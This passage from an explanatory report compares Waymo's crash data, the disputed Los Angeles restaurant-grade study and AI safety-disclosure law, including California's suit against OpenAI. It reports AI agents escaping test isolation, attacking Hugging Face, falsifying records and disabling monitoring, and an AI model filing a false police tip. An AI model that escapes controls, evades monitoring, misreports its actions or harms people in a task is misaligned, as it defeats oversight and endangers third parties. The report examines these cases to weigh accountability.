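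Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's vehicles with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims than those cars, and 88% fewer than cars of all ages, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate.

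Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, so there is nobody inside to injure during those miles. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag are down about as much as crashes that injure someone. This is a good answer and a reason to trust the airbag rate more than the injury rate.

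Waymo weights the benchmark's human crash rate toward the areas where its cars drive most, but acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the underlying method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a comparison of Waymo and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. The institute must have included less serious crashes that Waymo's airbag measure leaves out, since its human rate is much higher. IIHS is friendly toward Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's research chief praising the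 company's openness, but it did its own calculation.

The result did not settle the argument. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, but Waymo's page shows a 90% reduction in airbag crashes there, one of the largest it lists. The two results may cover different crashes or periods. A researcher could check this by comparing the crash lists, but few disagreements about an AI model's safety can be narrowed down this way.

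Waymo's page is less helpful for judging a new software release. The company pools the miles from all its versions, so the good record of older software could hide a bad update. Waymo does not claim that the crash rates prove its cars are "safe enough", a judgment it makes before each release through a separate process.

### Missing mileage and changing rules

An outsider could learn much less about the safety of a company's cars if the company reported its crashes but withheld its mileage. Suppose a rival of Waymo reports 20 airbag crashes. If its cars drove 100 million miles, its rate is 0.2 per million miles, lower than Waymo's. If they drove five million, its rate is 4.0, about two and a half times the human benchmark.

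If the rival also had the description of each crash blacked out, readers could no longer tell whether its car ran a red light or another driver hit it while it waited at one. They might also miss injuries, because some reports give the severity as unknown and mention an injury only in the description. Waymo includes those crashes in its injury count.

NHTSA warns that its records also contain errors, because companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. It is working with the companies to correct this.

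The reporting rules also changed on June 16, 2025, when an amendment significantly eased some of the requirements, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA wanted to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. The amendment removed the zip code from the form, which made crashes harder to locate, and NHTSA restored it that September.

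The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had planned a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026, the agency's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* sought approval to reinstate the reporting requirement for three years, with changes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. Without it, Waymo could still publish a crash list, but outsiders would lose their main way of finding crashes that the list left out.

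Waymo keeps a log of changes to its data and methods, with links to earlier versions of the files (Waymo, 2025). Anthropic's trust portal had no links to earlier versions of its compliance framework.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, and a score in the 80s earned a B. Cities within the county could choose whether to require display, and most required it within a year.

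*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that customers paid attention to the grades, with A restaurants taking in about 5% more revenue than B restaurants. Inspection scores also rose, but suspiciously many were at or just above 90, which suggested that inspectors were being generous. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors do not control.

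Admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles County fell by 13.3% in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The basic idea is to calculate

effect = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) − (*D*₁ − *D*₂)

where *F* is the change in foodborne admissions, *D* is the change in other digestive admissions, and 1 and 2 stand for Los Angeles and the comparison area. The second bracket removes anything that affected all digestive admissions in Los Angeles, such as a change in how readily hospitals admitted patients. Using a statistical model based on this idea, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced foodborne admissions by about 20%.

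Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the study's finding on foodborne illness.

### The reanalysis

Ho and colleagues had believed the finding and worked on food safety for three years before they reexamined it. They collected hospital data for 1983–2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used only 1995–1999, and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before restaurant grading began. The main cause appeared to be contamination at a single egg ranch.

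Illness was therefore already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its grades. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found nearly the same "effect".

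The table helps to explain another flaw in the model. It lists changes in the logarithm of admissions after grading began, where a change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| Type of illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The formula gives an effect of about zero for these numbers. But the original model used a single trend for both types of illness in the comparison area, replacing −0.19 and +0.09 with their average, −0.05. This made foodborne admissions in Los Angeles appear to fall much more than in the neighboring counties, and other digestive admissions appear to rise much more. Together these errors produced a spurious effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

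Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with all of California, where this error was smaller. Correcting the model while keeping their comparison area, years and diseases still gave an estimated effect of −0.20 for mandatory grades, a drop of about 18%. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison area. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still argued that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too.

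Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this unlikely. The supposed benefit appeared at full strength throughout Southern California in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants even in Los Angeles. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation because contaminated eggs could easily reach the whole region.

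In the reanalysis, the estimated effect of mandatory grades compared with the rest of Southern California is zero, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so grades may still have helped somewhat. Ho and colleagues did not dispute the effects on revenue or inspection scores. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after letter grades were introduced. That study also compares one city with the surrounding state, so something else that changed in the city could explain the result.

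Advocates are often less cautious. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which promotes restaurant grading, says grading programs have reduced foodborne illness and cites a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles. The grades were simple, popular and good for business at clean restaurants, but those facts don't show that they reduced hospital admissions.

### Counterparts in AI

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash list against a second record that Waymo cannot edit at will. Readers of an AI developer's safety page have no public, numbered list of that developer's incidents to check it against. Security advisories provide a similar list, but only for software flaws. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents had a second record because the victim, Hugging Face, published its own account.

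AI developers also lack a common denominator, like miles driven, for reporting misbehavior. Anthropic has reported it as a share of monitored outputs, while OpenAI has counted flags in a simulation based on its employees' coding tasks. Readers cannot compare these figures or check either total. Gray Swan's tests have a common denominator, but they do not measure behavior in customers' work.

AI developers would need to choose the unit carefully, because an agent can do far more damage in a day-long task than a chatbot can in one short answer. Some miles are also riskier than others, so Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. AI developers could similarly report how many times their agents exceeded their permissions per million coding tasks of similar length. An outside assessor could check the number of tasks against the company's usage records.

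Researchers tested the restaurant grades against hospital admissions. The closest measure for trust centers is sales, which Drata uses to judge their success, but that is like judging the grade cards by restaurant revenue. A better test would be whether harmful incidents became rarer after developers started publishing more about safety. Researchers would need incident rates from several years before the change, and rates from developers that didn't start publishing more. They could study the Los Angeles grades because hospitals had been keeping records for years before anyone proposed them. AI developers would likewise need to start counting incidents before the next safety label appears.

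## What the law requires, and what happens when a safety claim is false

California and the European Union now require large AI developers to report some safety information, and New York will soon do the same. Much of this information goes only to a regulator. If a company's public claims are false, states, customers and investors can also sue under older laws against deception, as California did against OpenAI in November 2026.

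### What SB 53 makes public

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

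The main duties are now in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to list every edit or keep the old version online, so a changelog as vague as the ones Zhu studied may well satisfy the law.

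A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. In the report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These reports and summaries go only to the state, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies, so customers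 will not learn from it whose model was responsible.

Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

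SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary chatbot, announces that two outside laboratories reviewed Heron 3.2 as its framework requires. If no review took place, the company has probably broken the law both by skipping the review and by lying about it.

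A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A company with billions in revenue would probably worry less about the penalty than about the publicity and handing over internal emails.

The law doesn't require anyone independent to check these documents. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The nearest substitute is the law's protection for employees who report safety violations, described in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis written for lawmakers. An employee who knows that the review of Heron never happened can tell the state, and the company may not punish them for it. This protection could be very valuable, but it only works if someone is willing to speak up.

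### An attack outside the reporting rules

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reportedly triggered no duty to disclose under SB 53. This is plausible because most categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or a catastrophic risk that materialized, and the attack resulted in none of these.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A prosecutor could argue that the agents' behavior fits, since they broke out of their isolation and some falsified their records. OpenAI could answer that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the law, the developer makes this judgment first, because the state may not know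 that anything happened.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training. The request was sensible, because the law requires transparency reports only at release, and OpenAI had just benefited from that gap. But covering models in training would solve only part of the problem unless the definition of an incident also changed, because customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack.

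Any extra incident reports would also go to the Office of Emergency Services and stay there, so they would inform the state but not customers reading OpenAI's trust portal.

### New York and the European Union

The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described SB 53 as part of a broader trend among US states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

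The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

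The code also calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched and found nobody qualified. The first exception seems backwards, because it requires a judgment about the model's safety before an outsider has examined it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company for supplying it with misleading information, among other grounds. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

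The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could dispute whether this exemption covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

| Law | Public | Regulator only | Independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; transparency report at release | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Not required; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
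| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Summary of training data; summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incident reports | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Safety framework; information about new models | Incident reports | Not required |

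The Commission's power to evaluate matters most in terms of the four grades of checkability. It lets a regulator choose the assessor for a claim that previously only people invited by the developer could test.

### When a trust page deceives customers

A trust page is also subject to ordinary consumer-protection law. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's standard, a company deceives its customers if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's attorney general can enforce it without identifying a customer who relied on the false claim.

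Courts excuse vague praise, known as puffery, because no reasonable buyer treats it as fact. "Trust and security are our top priority", from Contextual AI's website, is probably puffery. xAI's promise to delete stored requests after 30 days is specific enough to be false, so it is not puffery. The legal test is therefore close to asking whether an observation could refute the claim. Unfortunately, this makes the least informative statements the safest for a company to publish.

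The case of Pieces Technologies shows how the law treats a precise claim. Pieces sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarize patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that the company had deceived hospitals. They settled in September 2024, with Pieces denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty, so the case did not establish that the number was false.

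The claim would have been hard to prove. To put an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the rate, Pieces would have needed a clear definition of "severe" and, by the rule of three, about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations. In the settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would either explain what the measure meant and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor assess it. This is a good model for system cards, many of which omit the same details.

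Florida has applied deception law directly to an AI safety page. In June 2026, it filed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint opens with a picture of a post about ChatGPT's safety, followed by the words "Not so", according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In the post, OpenAI wrote that it works with experts to update its systems regularly and reduce risks to users.

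That target may be awkward for Florida because, if OpenAI does consult experts and update its systems, the sentence is true even if the updates were inadequate. Florida would have to show that the post gave a misleading overall impression, perhaps because it left out dangers OpenAI knew about. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or staying silent about them, and seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. These are allegations, and OpenAI has said in response to several such suits that it built protections into ChatGPT for children and continues to improve the model.

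Business customers can also get the claim written into the contract. Many software contracts exclude anything the seller wrote elsewhere, including on its website. A buyer relying on a sentence from a trust portal should therefore ask the vendor to copy it into the agreement, and take note if the vendor refuses.

### When investors read the page

Securities law can also apply to the same text. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds, whose product Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. One of the SEC's claims concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website that described its password rules and access controls to customers. In July 2024 a federal judge let that claim go ahead because investors could read the statement too. The judge dismissed claims about the company's more general blog posts and press releases, treating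 those statements as puffery.

The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The 2024 ruling still weakens the defense that trust pages are only for purchasing departments.

The rule for share prospectuses is stricter. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over a material false statement in its registration papers without proving intent to deceive. The company must also describe the main risks of the investment. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if its own testers had just reported the opposite.

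Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus is subject to these rules, and readers should account for that when comparing it with the company's public pages. A company has a strong reason to say in a prospectus what its testing might miss, because a clear warning helps protect it if the problem it warned about occurs. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic can write that it does "thorough testing" without mentioning those limits. The contrast is smaller with Anthropic's system cards, which already report unfavorable results.

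Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a warning there that a model might cause harm gives little idea of how likely the harm is. Readers will learn most from a specific fact that appears in one document but not the other.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

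The complaint's introduction identifies three main assurances by OpenAI, which the table compares with the state's evidence and OpenAI's position.

| OpenAI's assurance, in the state's paraphrase | Evidence the state sets against it | What OpenAI has acknowledged or answered |
|---|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It removes safeguards from models during training and experiments, and failed to follow its own internal policies | The models in the Hugging Face attack ran without the safeguards used in its products |
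| It monitored its models robustly and oversaw experiments constantly | It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | Early signs should have led to an earlier response; it has added monitoring |
| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from doing real damage | Agents attacked Hugging Face, other outside targets and OpenAI's own systems | Models got around the isolation controls; it is building more isolated environments |

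The state's evidence on the second and third assurances is fairly strong, because OpenAI conceded much of it in August. The claim about internal policies is harder to assess because the introduction does not identify the policies and outsiders can't read them.

Even where the facts are agreed, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading. Their exact wording will matter, and the introduction only paraphrases it. The attack would disprove a statement that agents could not reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment, but OpenAI could defend a statement that it takes monitoring seriously as puffery. The date also matters, because a description of the test environment might have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it and false by July.

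California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that is right, the public knew about only a third of them. How bad this is depends on what counts as losing control. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be much less alarming than 80 attacks on other companies. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" (quoted in Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026), which could easily give the impression that all 80 were attacks on other companies.

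California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

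Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups filed their own suit under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other examples, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which a footnote attributes to an Anthropic model. But similar incidents at competitors do not make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards true. The nonprofits may also have trouble getting a court to consider the facts, because private parties, unlike the attorney general, can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

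California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But in a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted individual misleading communications as violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

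In its nuisance claim, the state argues that testing such models without adequate controls endangers everyone who uses a networked computer. A court that accepted this could order OpenAI to change its testing even if OpenAI had made no false statements. This would be an ambitious use of an old doctrine, and OpenAI will probably point out that the known damage at Hugging Face was limited, with five customer datasets accessed.

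California's claims are still allegations, made "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a party expects to prove later. As of November 23, 2026, no court had ruled on whether any of OpenAI's statements was misleading. The latest development was a newsletter in which Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

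### Does the threat of a lawsuit make claims more accurate?

Critics argue that disclosure laws record what companies intend to do without verifying that they do it. SB 53 is open to this criticism because the developer writes the framework, assesses its own compliance and summarizes its own risks. The California Legislature seems to have known this. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it wrote that it wanted more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

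Published intentions have some effect, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework faced only embarrassment. Now it may owe a penalty. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published its framework. But such accusations are much less useful when nobody has to resolve them.

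If a false sentence can cost companies money, they will probably write more carefully, as supporters of liability expect, but they may do so by making claims vaguer rather than more accurate. A lawyer who worries about the claim "Heron refuses at least 95 of 100 requests" can ask the engineers to run the test again, or can change the sentence to "Heron is designed with safety in mind", which takes less work. SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague, because they must comply with their own frameworks and a precise framework is easier to violate. Six months after the law took effect, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with "acceptable" risk. A cautious lawyer would have favored the change, but nothing shows that legal worries were the reason for it.

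Liability can also penalize companies for disclosing safety problems. Boone reports that Bonta's case cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is entitled to use these documents, but a competitor that did the same research and published nothing would have given prosecutors less evidence, and other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed this.

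This problem is worst when disclosure is voluntary. If every large developer had to publish the same facts, an honest one would no longer give its critics more material than a secretive one. Lawmakers could start with the count of incidents, since California learned of the alleged 80 only after it began an investigation. SB 53 could require each large developer to publish, every three months, how many times its agents left their permitted environment, using an industry-wide definition. A developer that reported 27 incidents when its records contained 80 would then have made a false statement of fact, which the state could prove without arguing about what "robust monitoring" means.
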